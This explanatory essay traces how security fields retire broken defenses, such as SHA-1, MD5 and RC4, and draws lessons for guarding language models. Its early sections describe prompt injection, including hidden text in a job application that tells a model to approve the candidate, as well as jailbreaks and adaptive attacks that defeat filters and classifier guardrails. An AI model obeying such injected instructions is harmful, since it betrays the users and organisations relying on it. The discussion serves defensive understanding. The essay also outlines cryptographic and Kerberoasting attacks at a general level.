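# How security fields retire defenses known to be broken, and what AI safety can learn

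## What it means to break, deprecate and remove a defense

Computer security protects computers and the information on them from misuse. Its defenses include passwords, secret designs, filters that block suspicious input, and ciphers, which scramble data so that only someone with the key can read it. Many once-standard defenses turned out not to work, and the field has withdrawn some of them, often years after someone demonstrated the failure. AI developers have built their own defenses to stop models from helping with harmful requests or obeying a stranger's instructions, and researchers have defeated many of these too. Both fields face the question of what has to happen before people stop relying on a defense that has been shown not to work.

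Almost every defense stops some attackers. Even a cheap bicycle lock stops a passer-by without tools. So "does not work" needs a definition, and cryptography, the study of ciphers and related methods, is the natural place to look for one.

### What counts as broken

In the sense that matters for withdrawal, a defense is broken when an attacker who knows its design can defeat it at a cost that real attackers can pay. (Cryptographers sometimes use the word more strictly, for any attack that beats trying every key, even an attack nobody could afford.)

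The assumption that the attacker knows the design comes from military ciphers. In *La cryptographie militaire* (1883), the Dutch linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs listed six requirements for a cipher that an army could use. The second, now known as Kerckhoffs's principle, is that the system must not need secrecy and could fall into the enemy's hands without harm. He meant secrecy of the equipment, such as tables, codebooks and machines. The key was separate, short enough to remember and easy to change. He reasoned that if many officers carry the equipment, the enemy may capture a copy in any engagement, even if nobody turns traitor.

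Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, applied the idea to computers under the name "open design". A mechanism should depend on the secrecy of keys or passwords and never on the attacker's ignorance of how it works. Outsiders can then review the design without weakening it, and skeptical users can check it themselves. They also thought it unrealistic to keep the design of any widely distributed system secret. They recorded an objection, which they associated with military security, that a mechanism should survive disclosure but its owner should keep the design secret anyway, because secrecy increases the effort an attack takes and the risk of getting caught. The objection is reasonable, but it doesn't change the standard, because an owner can keep the design secret and still test the defense as though the attacker had it.

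In machine learning, secrecy seems to provide rather little protection. Papernot (2018), in *A Marauder's Map of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, gave two reasons. First, an insider may leak the model, or someone may recover it from a device that runs it. Second, an attacker who can only send queries can use the answers to train a substitute, then look for inputs that fool it. Those inputs often fool the original model too.

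The other part of the definition is the effort an attack takes. Saltzer and Schroeder used the term "work factor" for comparing the effort needed to get around a mechanism with the resources of a likely attacker. Their example was a four-letter password, which can be adequate against a person typing guesses but not against a computer. There are 456,976 possible passwords. Someone typing one guess every ten seconds at a terminal would need about 53 days to try them all, while a computer trying a million a second would need less than half a second.

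Kerckhoffs had already faced a similar argument from some authorities, who held that a military cipher only had to resist for three or four hours because orders soon go out of date. He answered that some messages matter for much longer, such as those from a besieged town to the army coming to relieve it. He added that an enemy who has worked out the key from one message can read every later message in that key at once. The effort needed for a single attack can therefore make a defense look stronger than it is, because the attacker doesn't have to repeat that effort.

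For many mechanisms, nobody can calculate a work factor. As Saltzer and Schroeder pointed out, an attacker often gets in by finding an error in the implementation, and nobody can reliably estimate how long that search will take. Defenders then have to test the mechanism instead, and the result depends heavily on who attacks it.

A static test runs a defense against a fixed list of known attacks. An adaptive attacker studies the defense, tries an attack and revises it based on the result. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) tested 12 recent defenses for language models against adaptive attacks. For most of the 12, the attack success rate (the share of attempts or test scenarios in which the attacker gets what the defense should prevent) exceeded 90%. The designers of most of these defenses had reported rates near zero. MetaSecAlign, for example, had a reported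 rate of 2% against static attacks in a standard test environment, but an adaptive attack in the same environment succeeded 96% of the time.

The gap exists because a static list consists of attacks that worked on earlier systems. Designers know what is on the list, and some train their defenses on similar examples, but attackers have no reason to limit themselves to it. Nasr and colleagues found that defenses supported by little more than a near-zero score on a public benchmark were often among the easiest to break. Papernot had noted the more general problem that attacking takes much less effort when the defender must commit first.

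One practical, repeatable attack is enough to show that a defense is broken, but passing even many good adaptive tests doesn't prove that it is secure. Saltzer and Schroeder call security a negative requirement because the aim is that no unauthorized use ever happens, and a proof would have to anticipate every possible threat. At best, an evaluator can try hard to break the defense and fail.

It is less settled how much computing power a tester should be allowed. Nasr and colleagues allow the attacker a great deal, because they want to know whether a defense works at all, not how hard it is to beat. One objection is that this standard condemns defenses that would hold up against the attackers a product actually meets. They reply that cryptography also relies on attacks needing too much computation, but the amount needed is beyond the reach of current technology, so a defense that a cluster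 of ordinary AI chips can break in 24 hours isn't comparable. This answer seems right for a defense meant to stop organized criminals or governments, but it is less convincing for one meant to discourage bored teenagers, which is better judged against the resources those attackers actually have.

### Four statuses and four events

A defense stays in use for some time after someone breaks it. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which decides what cryptography federal agencies may use, has terms for this period. *Transitioning the Use of Cryptographic Algorithms and Key Lengths* (Barker and Roginsky, 2024) defines four statuses.

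| Status | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptable | Agencies may use it, following NIST's guidance | Encrypting data with AES, the current standard cipher |
| Deprecated | Agencies may still use it, but it carries some security risk, which the owner of the data must weigh | Using SHA-1 to protect data, outside digital signatures, until the end of 2030 |
| Disallowed | Agencies may no longer use it for the stated purpose | Encrypting data with Triple DES, an older cipher |
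| Legacy use | Agencies may use it only on data that someone protected earlier | Decrypting old files with Triple DES |

SHA-1 is a hash function, a procedure that condenses data of any length into a short fingerprint. The definitions come from a draft that NIST released for comment in October 2024, when the latest final version was Barker and Roginsky's 2019 revision.

NIST assigns a status to each use of an algorithm, which is why Triple DES appears twice in the table. Legacy use allows an agency to open its old files, but by default software should treat the data as unprotected. For an old digital signature, the program can run the check and then treat the signature as invalid whatever the result, or at least show a warning. Less can be done about old encryption, because an eavesdropper who copied the file years ago can break the encryption whether or not the owner ever decrypts the file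 again. Barker and Roginsky therefore advise telling the user that the file is no longer confidential and replacing any secrets it may have exposed.

The statuses also help distinguish four events that people tend to confuse: a researcher publishes an attack, an authority warns against the defense, an authority bans it, and the last user stops using it. Different people bring about each event, and years can pass between them. Researchers need no one's permission to publish an attack. A warning needs to come from a body that others listen to, and like deprecation, it leaves the decision to the user. A ban binds only those the authority has power over. NIST, for example, writes its rules for federal agencies that protect sensitive but unclassified information, and companies can choose whether to follow them. Usually no register records who still uses a defense, so nobody can say for certain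 when the last user has stopped.

Kerckhoffs was already complaining about the first of these gaps. He was astonished that scholars and professors taught ciphers, and recommended them for war, when any moderately experienced codebreaker could find the key in under an hour. The French war ministry had even had a demonstration. During the Russo-Turkish war, a coded dispatch arrived while the head of the cipher office was away, and the minister asked his son, a staff officer, to try reading it without the key. It took him a few hours. Kerckhoffs attributed the misplaced confidence partly to neglect. Governments had closed the offices that opened and deciphered private mail, the study of codebreaking had declined, and there was no serious work on the subject to counter some authors' loose claims.

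A more recent case is SQL injection, an attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a command on the database behind it. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, gives a rough chronology. Descriptions of the attack date from the 1990s, but attacks peaked only around 2010, when many websites relied on such databases and few had dealt with the risk. It took a decade of break-ins and leaks to bring better defaults, and the attack is now rare. He fears that prompt injection will follow the same course.

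### How instructions reach a language model

A large language model, the kind of system behind a chatbot, produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes which token is likely to come next, given all the text so far. Developers steer the model partly through a system prompt, which is a set of instructions they place before the conversation. NIST (2025), in a taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, gives the example of a prompt telling the model that it is a helpful financial assistant who answers concisely. A system prompt can also contain safety rules, such as topics to refuse.

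The rest of the text comes from the user and, more and more, from elsewhere: web pages, emails, documents, the output of other programs. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, ranks these sources. The company's fixed rules come first and its system messages second, followed by instructions from the developer of the application and then those from the user. Quoted text and the output of tools carry no authority unless a higher-ranking instruction grants them some. (Usage differs a little here. OpenAI reserves "system message" for its own text and calls the application developer's text a "developer message"; most people would call either one a system prompt.)

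This ranking describes how the model should behave, but the model's basic design does not enforce it. Before the model processes the messages, software turns them into a single sequence of tokens that contains both the developer's rules and the stranger's email. NIST traces many security problems in language-model applications to this lack of separate channels for instructions and data. OpenAI trains its models to respect the ranking but acknowledges that the models in use do not yet fully do so.

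SQL injection, a related problem in databases, has a real cure. A parameterized query keeps the command separate from the user's text, so the database can never execute that text, whatever it contains. Language models have no such separation between instructions and data. Inside them, David C writes, "there is only ever 'next token'". Researchers have tried training models to favor real instructions over text in the data that looks like instructions, and marking for the model which text is data. He regards these methods as attempts to overlay the distinction on a technology that lacks it, and thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever fix the problem in language models as thoroughly as SQL injection.

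Attackers exploit this openness to text in two main ways. In a jailbreak, the attacker is the user, who tries to get the model to produce something its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is usually the victim, because someone else hid instructions in material the model processes. David C gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications, one of which contains hidden text telling the model to approve the candidate. According to Nasr and colleagues, jailbreaks usually concern generally harmful content, whereas injections hurt particular people, for instance by leaking their private data or deleting their files through tools the model controls. NIST uses "prompt injection" more broadly, to include users who override the system prompt themselves. The narrower sense is more useful for judging defenses because it separates attacks by who gets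 hurt.

A developer can put a filter in front of the model, to check what the user typed or what a web page contains, or behind it, to check the answer before anyone sees it. If the filter flags the text, the system withholds it and typically returns a stock refusal. The simplest filter is a keyword filter, a program that blocks text containing listed words or patterns. A classifier guardrail is a separate trained model that estimates whether the text is harmful. Filters are attractive because a developer can add one without changing the main model. But a classifier is usually a neural network too, so it has a neural network's weaknesses, and Nasr and colleagues found text that both got past the filter and misled the model behind it.

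### Two ways to err

The owner of a broken defense can go wrong by keeping it and can go wrong by dropping it.

A useless defense does damage mainly when people trust it. A company that believes its filter stops prompt injection may let the model send email and delete files, which it would never have allowed without the filter, and it ends up worse off than with no defense. David C tells readers to beware of any product whose makers claim that it can "stop" prompt injection, and to prefer vendors who understand how their product reduces the risk.

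Removing a weak defense can let through attacks that it was still blocking. Nasr and colleagues defeated every detector they tested but still call detectors useful, within limits, for blocking some unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder wrote that features that prevent mistakes are often essential, but that a feature someone can deliberately bypass has little value as protection. By that reasoning, a keyword filter that catches careless or half-hearted misuse may well be worth running, but its owner should not claim that it protects against people who deliberately try to bypass it.

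How much harm a weak defense still prevents is an empirical question, but the usual experiments do little to answer it. An attack success rate of 95% measures how often determined attackers succeed. The defense's benefit also depends on how many of the people who encounter it are determined, which no laboratory attack can measure. It is also easier to assign blame for removing a defense too early than for keeping it too long. If a company switches off a filter and something bad gets through the next day, everyone knows whom to blame, but the false confidence from keeping a broken filter builds up gradually and is hard to trace to a particular day or person. This may be part of the reason security measures tend to accumulate.

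NIST's rule for legacy use suggests that both errors can sometimes be avoided by leaving the old mechanism running but no longer trusting whatever passes it. For a language model, this would mean keeping the filter on but giving the model only the powers that would be tolerable without the filter. David C recommends something similar, with ordinary software outside the model limiting what the system can do, so that a model processing email from strangers has no access to tools one would not give a stranger. If the remaining risk is too high, he says, the job may not be a good one for a language model.

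## SHA-1: from the first attack in 2005 to removal in 2030

NIST plans to finish withdrawing SHA-1 on 31 December 2030, about 25 years after the cryptographer Xiaoyun Wang announced the first serious attack on it. For most of that time, researchers published estimates of what an attack would cost, so we can compare what people knew about SHA-1 with what they did about it.

### How a collision forges a signature

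SHA-1 turns a file into a 160-bit fingerprint called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing a single letter gives a completely different one. The US National Security Agency designed the function, and NIST made it a federal standard in 1995. Many kinds of software came to use it, including for digital signatures. To sign a document, the signer's software computes the document's hash and signs that, rather than the full text, with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can then check that the signature fits the hash of the document they received.

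There are far more possible files than hashes, so some different files must share a hash, which is called a collision. A signature is secure only if nobody can find a collision. Suppose an attacker finds two contracts with the same hash, one fair and one ruinous. He asks the victim to sign the fair one and then attaches the signature to the other. The signature still passes verification, because it covers only the hash.

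The attacker has to prepare both documents himself. None of the attacks described here can match the hash of a document that someone else has already written, which is a much harder problem. The danger is therefore mainly in cases where one party signs what another party has written. NIST (2006) named two such cases, timestamps and certificates.

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website. Companies called certificate authorities sign them, and a browser accepts a certificate if it trusts the authority that signed it. Netcraft's *NIST continues using SHA-1 algorithm after banning it* (2014) explained how an attacker could use a collision to impersonate any website. He would prepare two certificates with the same hash, an ordinary one for a website and one that made him a certificate authority. After a real authority signed the first, he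 would copy the signature to the second. He could then issue certificates for any website.

Finding a SHA-1 collision by trial and error takes about 2^80 hashes, or 1.2 million billion billion. Someone who hashes *n* files can compare about *n*²/2 pairs, and each pair matches with probability 1 in 2^160. With 2^80 files there are about 2^159 pairs, so the expected number of matches is about one half, and a little more work makes a collision likely. (For the same reason, 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday.) Any method that takes fewer steps is a break in cryptographers' strict sense.

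### The precedent of MD5

Many systems also used an older hash function, MD5. At a conference in August 2004, researchers announced that they had broken MD5 and several other hash functions. NIST (2004) responded that SHA-1 was still sound, since the researchers had broken only a weakened variant of it. No one had announced an attack on the full function, but NIST already planned to phase out SHA-1 by 2010 because advancing technology would make its 160-bit hashes too short.

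MD5 stayed in use, and Marc Stevens, a cryptographer at the Dutch research institute CWI, recalled two consequences in CWI's *Industry deprecation proved to be too slow* (2017). In 2009, he and an international team used an MD5 collision to create a rogue certificate authority as a demonstration. Flame, a piece of spying malware, followed in 2012. Its makers, whom Stevens described as nation states, had used an MD5 collision to disguise malicious software as Windows updates and infect chosen computers in the Middle East.

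When Stevens analyzed Flame, he found a previously unknown variant of the collision attack on MD5. Somebody had evidently done original research and kept it secret. The cheapest published attack on a hash function therefore sets only an upper limit on the cost of an attack, since a government may have a cheaper one.

### The falling cost of an attack

Wang's 2005 attack needed about 2^69 steps, and she soon reduced that to an estimated 2^63. Nobody had run the attack to completion, so no collision had been found. NIST nevertheless accepted in April 2006 that the attack was practical, calling 2^63 steps "plainly within the realm of feasibility for a high-resource attacker". It told federal agencies to stop relying on new SHA-1 signatures by the end of 2010.

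The replacement, a family of functions called SHA-2, already existed. Its most common member produces 256-bit hashes, so a trial-and-error search for a collision takes about 2^128 steps. NIST thought similar techniques might one day work against SHA-2 and planned a public competition for another function. The winner became SHA-3 in 2015.

NIST did not keep to its 2010 deadline. *SP 800-131A* (2011), the first edition of its guidance on the status of each algorithm, deprecated SHA-1 for new signatures from 2011 through 2013 and disallowed it after that. The published reasons for the three extra years concerned 1,024-bit signature keys, not SHA-1. NIST had expected attackers to be close to breaking these keys by 2010, but progress had been slower. Researchers first factored a 768-bit number in December 2009 and estimated that a 1,024-bit one would be a thousand times harder. Some widely used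 protocols also still required 1,024-bit keys.

This was a reasonable argument for keeping the keys, but it didn't apply to SHA-1, because the attacks on it had improved. NIST put the keys and SHA-1 on the same schedule because both had a nominal strength of 80 bits. It acknowledged that researchers had reported attacks on SHA-1 but kept the figure of 80 bits for signatures "for the purpose of discussion".

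| Method | Steps | Saving over trial and error |
|---|---|---|
| Trial and error | 2^80 | none |
| Wang's attack, 2005 | 2^69 | about 2,000 times |
| Wang's improved estimate, by 2006 | 2^63 | about 130,000 times |
| Best published estimate, early 2014 | about 2^61 | about 520,000 times |
| First actual collision, 2017 | 2^63.1 | about 120,000 times |

The cost of attacking SHA-1 fell faster than people expected. Netcraft cited a 2012 estimate that an attack using rented cloud computers would cost $2.77 million that year and $700,000 by 2015. In autumn 2015, Stevens and two co-authors calculated that an attack using graphics processors rented from Amazon would cost about $75,000 to $120,000. A well-funded criminal group could afford that, so SHA-1 signatures were by then broken in practice, even though nobody had yet published a collision.

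CWI and Google published the first SHA-1 collision on 23 February 2017, after more than two years of joint work. It consisted of two PDF files with the same SHA-1 hash but different visible contents. *The first collision for full SHA-1* (Stevens, Bursztein and colleagues, 2017) puts the total effort at 2^63.1 steps, about 6,500 years on a single ordinary processor plus 100 years on a single graphics processor. Trial and error would have taken 2^80 steps, roughly 120,000 times as many. The effort was also very close to the figure that NIST had called feasible eleven years earlier.

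The 2017 method worked only if both files began with the same data, which the attackers had designed so that they could control what each file displayed. In 2020 Gaëtan Leurent and Thomas Peyrin removed this limitation in *SHA-1 is a Shambles*, which demonstrated a chosen-prefix collision. In this kind of collision, the attacker starts from two different beginnings and adds data to each until the hashes match. This is more useful for forging certificates, because the two certificates can name different owners from the start. The team behind the rogue MD5 authority had used the same kind of collision. When NIST (2022) opened a review of its hash standard that June, it cited Leurent and Peyrin's work to explain why it planned to remove SHA-1 altogether.

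### How browsers enforced a deadline

NIST's ban on new SHA-1 signatures took effect at the start of 2014. On 23 January the certificate authority VeriSign issued a certificate for NIST's own website, signed using SHA-1. Netcraft found it, along with new SHA-1 certificates on a Navy site, several bankruptcy court systems and healthcare.gov. NIST replaced the certificate on its main site on 5 February, after Netcraft published its findings, but its file-transfer site still had a SHA-1 certificate.

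Few other websites had stopped using SHA-1 either. More than 98% of certificates in use had SHA-1 signatures, as did more than 92% of those issued so far that year. NIST's ban didn't bind private companies, and even at federal agencies, certificates that violated it still worked. Whoever ordered the certificate for NIST's website may not have known which hash function it used.

Microsoft was in a stronger position, because Windows checks certificates on behalf of many programs. The company had announced that it would phase out SHA-1 certificates by the end of 2016. Netcraft expected this plan, rather than NIST's ban, to force certificate authorities to change. It counted more than 256,000 SHA-1 certificates that were due to expire after the start of 2017, which their owners would now have to replace early. In 2014 Google announced that its Chrome browser would phase out SHA-1 too.

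Websites began moving to SHA-2 in earnest in 2015, according to CWI, and browsers started marking SHA-1 certificates as insecure in 2017. Certificate authorities had stopped issuing them by 1 January 2017, SecurityWeek reported. CWI and Google published their collision less than eight weeks after that date.

Browser deadlines worked where NIST's ban had not, because they made delay harm website owners as well as their visitors. A forged certificate mainly harms visitors, who can't tell or change which hash function a site uses. A browser warning drives those visitors away, which gives the website's owner a reason to act. It also leaves certificate authorities with little reason to sell certificates that browsers reject.

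The deadlines did not cover every use of SHA-1. Microsoft's policy applied only to programs that relied on a particular Windows function to check certificates, so it left out older browsers and many hardware devices. *Considerations for Achieving Crypto Agility* (Barker, Chen and colleagues, 2025) notes that TLS, the protocol that secures web connections, had to keep allowing SHA-1 signatures in certain circumstances so that old and new systems could still connect. NIST's ban also allowed for exceptions in its guidance on particular protocols.

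Browser makers still use this power, and can now act faster. Johnson (2026) reports in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration* that from 15 March 2027 Chrome will reject certificate authority keys that use ECDSA P-256, a common signature method, and show visitors a full-page warning. Google gave little more than three months' notice and no explanation, amid announcements that AI companies had found weaknesses in some current cryptography.

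### Procurement as enforcement

Browsers can enforce deadlines for websites, but SHA-1 has many other uses. Software can combine it with a secret key to check that nobody has altered a message (a method called HMAC), or use it to derive new keys from old ones. NIST found in 2006 that Wang's attack didn't seem to affect these uses, since they don't depend on strong collision resistance. NIST therefore kept allowing them, which explains much of the gap between the ban on signatures and the final date in 2030.

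NIST is relying largely on the federal government's buying power to end these uses. Its Cryptographic Module Validation Program assesses modules, the hardware or software components that carry out encryption and related tasks. Federal agencies need validated modules, and each module needs a new validation every five years. In December 2022, NIST announced that any module that still has SHA-1 as an approved algorithm after 31 December 2030 will go on a "historical list" (NIST, 2022). The federal government cannot buy modules that still use SHA-1 after that date. NIST gave companies eight years to submit new versions and advised them to do so early, because submissions tend to pile up before a deadline.

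Such a rule is easier to apply than a general instruction to agencies. An official buying a product needs to check only its validation status and doesn't have to understand hash functions, while a company that keeps SHA-1 in its products loses federal sales. A company that removes SHA-1 for its federal customers may also find it simpler to sell everyone the same version. But the rule doesn't directly bind companies that don't sell to the US government, and a ban on purchases doesn't by itself remove equipment that agencies already own.

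### Was the industry too slow?

On the day of the 2017 announcement, Stevens complained that much of the industry had been too slow to abandon SHA-1, even though researchers had exposed weaknesses from 2005 onward and NIST had deprecated it in 2011. He said people should have learned from MD5.

The industry's main defense is that switching early could break things. In 2006 most systems in use did not yet support SHA-2, and NIST expected that many might not for several more years. A website that switched first would have shut out visitors whose software could not check the new signatures. Windows XP supported SHA-2 only from its third service pack, released in 2008, and Windows Server 2003 needed a special update. Netcraft saw some benefit in cutting off Windows XP machines without that service pack, presumably because they were insecure in other ways, but this would still have hurt anyone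 who couldn't afford to upgrade.

Nobody had produced a SHA-1 collision either, and for eleven years finding one had seemed impractical. Stevens and colleagues call this a key reason why many companies were reluctant to move. In *Announcing the first SHA1 collision* (2017), they hoped that a practical attack would "finally convince the industry" to change. Companies had to pay for new software, and they were apparently harder to persuade with an estimate of 2^63 steps than a standards body was.

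Compatibility explains the early delay fairly well, but it explains the delay after 2008 less well. By February 2014, more than five years after the Windows XP update, only 1.86% of valid web certificates used the main SHA-2 function. Most of the web then switched within about three years, once Microsoft and Google had set dates. This suggests that much of the remaining delay came from everyone waiting for someone else to go first. Earlier deadlines from the browser makers could probably have saved several years with tolerable disruption.

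However, both of Stevens's examples of a hash function failing in practice involved MD5, not SHA-1. Certificate authorities stopped issuing SHA-1 certificates before the first public collision, but this was in time only if nobody had already found a collision in secret. After Flame, that is hard to take for granted. Stevens's complaint therefore seems fair for signatures and certificates. It is much less convincing for HMAC and similar uses, where a collision helps an attacker little and a rushed replacement might have caused more trouble than it prevented.

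Barker and colleagues recommend designing systems for "crypto agility", the ability to swap one algorithm for another without disrupting the system. Designers often assumed that an algorithm would last as long as the system that used it, which made the algorithm hard to replace. NIST had to allow more time to replace SHA-1 partly because many applications lacked crypto agility.

### Living with a broken function

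Some systems could not abandon SHA-1 quickly, and old files still carry SHA-1 signatures. In 2013, Stevens had published a way to reduce the risk. His method, counter-cryptanalysis, detects whether a file was made with a known type of collision attack, without needing the other file in the pair.

The detection method works because the known attacks depend on particular patterns of difference between the two files. Given one file, the program tries each pattern, reconstructs the corresponding part of the missing file, and checks whether the two would collide. An honest file has practically no chance of being flagged. When CWI and Google announced the 2017 collision, they offered a free tool based on the method, and Google added automatic checks for colliding PDFs to Gmail and Google Drive. They waited 90 days before releasing the code for making such PDFs.

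The great advantage of detection is that the person receiving a file can adopt it without anyone else changing anything. Moving to SHA-2, by contrast, requires the signer and everyone who checks the signature to have compatible software. But a detector recognizes only attacks that depend on patterns someone has already worked out, so an attacker with a new method, as Flame's creators had, might get past it. Detection therefore helps during a transition but is a poor reason to postpone one.

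Certificate authorities could also make forgery harder by putting an unpredictable serial number in each certificate. To forge a certificate, an attacker must know exactly what the authority will sign before he computes the collision, so he would have to guess the serial number in advance. The CA/Browser Forum, a group of certificate authorities and browser makers, recommended at least 20 random bits in every serial number, which gives more than a million possibilities.

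### The paperwork still to come

NIST said that before the 2030 date it would publish FIPS 180-5 (a new hash standard without SHA-1), revise SP 800-131A (its guidance on algorithm status), and plan the transition for module validation. It also said the SHA-1 specification would remain available for legacy use after 2030.

The first two tasks appear to be unfinished. In March 2023, NIST's *Decision to Revise FIPS 180-4, Secure Hash Standard (SHS)* confirmed that the new standard would drop SHA-1, but drafting had not begun. In April 2026 NIST still listed FIPS 180-5 as a planned publication. Barker and Roginsky's 2024 draft is still the latest version of SP 800-131A Revision 3. NIST's *News & Updates* lists neither a draft of FIPS 180-5 nor a final Revision 3 in 2025 or between 25 June and 22 October 2026.

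Part of the delay may come from the larger transition to post-quantum cryptography, meaning algorithms designed to withstand quantum computers. Barker and Roginsky wrote that they would revise their draft to match NIST's schedule for that transition. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, 2026), NIST's final report on the transition, came out in October 2026. But on 3 December NIST said it was preparing a faster timetable for retiring older algorithms, so the guidance may change again before it is final. Until then, the 2019 revision remains in force, alongside a hash standard that still includes SHA-1.

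## RC4: banned on the web in 2015, on by default in Windows until 2026

RC4, a fast and simple cipher that Ron Rivest designed in 1987, protected about half of all encrypted web traffic by 2013. NIST has been withdrawing SHA-1 in stages, but the body that writes internet standards banned RC4 from web encryption all at once in February 2015. The ban did not cover the Windows login system, which kept accepting RC4 by default for another eleven years.

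### What a biased keystream gives away

RC4 is a stream cipher. It stretches a short secret key into a long run of random-looking bytes (numbers from 0 to 255) called the keystream. It then combines each message byte P with the matching keystream byte Z to get an encrypted byte C = P ⊕ Z, where ⊕ is an operation called XOR. XORing with the same byte twice restores the original, so a recipient who has the key can generate the same keystream and apply it again to get the message back.

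If every value of Z is equally likely, an eavesdropper who sees C learns nothing about P. In 2001 Itsik Mantin and a co-author showed that the second byte of RC4's keystream is zero about once in 128 times, twice as often as it should be. Combining a message byte with zero leaves it unchanged. If someone sends the same message many times, each time under a new key, the most common value for the second byte of the encrypted copies is therefore the second byte of the message. The eavesdropper needs several thousand copies to find it this way, because a single copy reveals almost nothing.

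For twelve years nobody turned such biases into an attack on web encryption (TLS). TLS uses the second keystream byte to encrypt part of a setup message that differs every time, so Mantin's bias did not help attackers there. In *On the Security of RC4 in TLS*, AlFardan, Bernstein and colleagues (2013) measured the biases at each of the first 256 positions and used them all together. Their target was a login cookie, the short text a website uses to recognize someone who has already logged in. The attacker lures the victim to a web page whose script makes the browser contact the target site repeatedly. The browser attaches the cookie each time, and the attacker records the encrypted traffic and analyzes it later.

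With 2^26 connections (about 67 million), this method recovered each of the first 40 usable bytes more than half the time. With 2^32 connections, it recovered each of the first 220 more than 96% of the time. But browsers usually send cookies after those 220 bytes, so the team built another attack from biases in pairs of neighboring bytes, which recur throughout the keystream. With 13 × 2^30 encryptions (about 14 billion), that attack recovered all 16 bytes of a cookie-sized text every time.

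At a thousand requests a second, 14 billion requests take more than five months. AlFardan and colleagues accepted that people could question the practical relevance of their attacks, and described them as close to practical. RC4 was therefore not yet practical for ordinary attackers to break, though it was far weaker than its 128-bit key suggested.

### How BEAST brought RC4 back

Websites had meanwhile been moving toward RC4. In September 2011 Thai Duong and Juliano Rizzo revealed BEAST, an attack on TLS 1.0, then the common version. It exploited a flaw in how TLS 1.0 used CBC, a method of chaining together the fixed-size chunks of data that a block cipher such as AES encrypts. The quickest workaround was for servers to prefer a cipher that didn't use CBC, and RC4 was the only good candidate that most browsers supported. Sullivan recalls in *Killing RC4* that most server operators made the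 change, including his own company, Cloudflare, which handles web traffic for many sites. He describes RC4 in 2011 as an old cipher "in its twilight".

RC4 spread ten years after cryptographers had published its weaknesses, because something else had failed. By 2013, it protected about 50% of the traffic in a survey of 16 billion connections. In his slides *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites in TLS*, the Microsoft engineer Andrei Popov wrote that about 90% of secure websites supported RC4, and that browser makers couldn't disable it because it was so popular.

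The switch was defensible as an emergency measure, because Duong and Rizzo had a working attack and nobody had yet shown how to use RC4's biases against TLS. Nobody had set an end date, though. Browser and operating system makers fixed BEAST on their side within a few years, but many servers kept preferring RC4.

By 2014 Sullivan thought RC4 had become a greater risk than BEAST. An attacker has to carry out BEAST live against a chosen victim, which creates a lot of suspicious traffic. But anyone who had recorded RC4 traffic could decrypt it once someone found a good enough attack, and he estimated that up to half of the previous two years' internet traffic was at risk. He also thought intelligence agencies might already have such an attack.

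### Banning RC4 and counting who still needed it

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes the internet's technical standards, banned RC4 in every version of TLS with RFC 7465, *Prohibiting RC4 Cipher Suites* (Popov, 2015). Browsers and other clients must not offer RC4, servers must not choose it, and a server must end the connection if a client offers nothing else. The ban had no transition period, even though Popov described the attacks as only "on the verge of becoming practically exploitable".

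The IETF cannot make anyone follow its standards, so removing RC4 depended on companies that were accountable to their users. They needed to know how many connections would fail without RC4. Ordinary usage figures overstated that number, because many servers that used RC4 also supported a better cipher.

Cloudflare got a better figure in May 2014 by moving RC4 to the bottom of its servers' list of preferences, so that they used it only with visitors who supported nothing else. The share of visitors using RC4 fell to 0.0009%. Nine months later the company switched RC4 off. In *End of the road for RC4*, Graham-Cumming gives a much lower figure for May 2014, 0.000002% of requests rather than visitors, and says it had since halved. Old phones and Windows XP accounted for 80% of what remained. Some of the rest came from schools, hospitals and other large institutions whose computers were up to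 date but whose firewalls intercepted secure traffic and re-encrypted it with RC4.

Mozilla did a similar test from the other end of the connection, in its Firefox browser. In 2014 akr filed *RC4 Considered Harmful*, a request on Mozilla's public bug tracker to disable the cipher. A developer replied that Firefox couldn't drop it yet because at least 15% of connections in a test version used it. The developers then changed Firefox to offer RC4 only when retrying a connection that had failed without it. In an early test version, RC4's share of connections fell from about 28% to about 1%. By spring 2015 it was 0.12% in the version most people used.

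Mozilla still waited, because the few sites that needed RC4 included banks and payment services. One commenter couldn't have used his credit card online without it. The developer Masatoshi Kimura wanted the cipher gone but feared that users would blame Firefox for the failures and switch to Google's Chrome. He said he would not "jump off a cliff just because an RFC is saying to do so". Payment sites may also have had a reason to keep RC4, since commenters suspected that security audits still penalized sites for being vulnerable to the BEAST attack but not for using RC4. In March 2015 akr reported that having RC4 enabled now meant failing a payment-card audit. Firefox turned RC4 off by default in version 44, in January 2016.

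By then attacks had improved too. In July 2015 commenters pointed to new research showing how to recover a cookie within days. The browser makers had begun removing RC4 before that research existed, which is probably why they could finish so soon afterward.

Mozilla's count did not cover internal sites well. When someone asked in 2016 how many sites still needed RC4, the answer was that they were probably internal.

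### RC4 inside company networks

Most large organizations manage their Windows computers with Active Directory, Microsoft's system for controlling who can use which parts of a network. When an employee's computer connects to a file server, it first requests a ticket from a central server, the domain controller, and then presents that ticket to the file server. This exchange follows a protocol called Kerberos. The domain controller encrypts the ticket with a key computed from the file server's account password.

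Any user can request such a ticket for any service account. An attacker who has taken over one laptop can therefore get a ticket, copy it to his own computer and try passwords until one decrypts it. The network can't lock him out after too many wrong guesses, because he makes the guesses there. Tim Medin presented this attack in 2014 and called it Kerberoasting.

The weakness here is how Windows turns a password into an RC4 key, not the biases that got RC4 banned from the web. Windows applies a fast, outdated hash function once, whereas for AES it repeats a hashing step 4,096 times, which slows every guess. On his blog Cryptography Engineering (2025), the cryptographer Matthew Green cites a test in which one high-end graphics card tried 4.18 billion passwords a second against RC4 tickets and 6.8 million against AES tickets.

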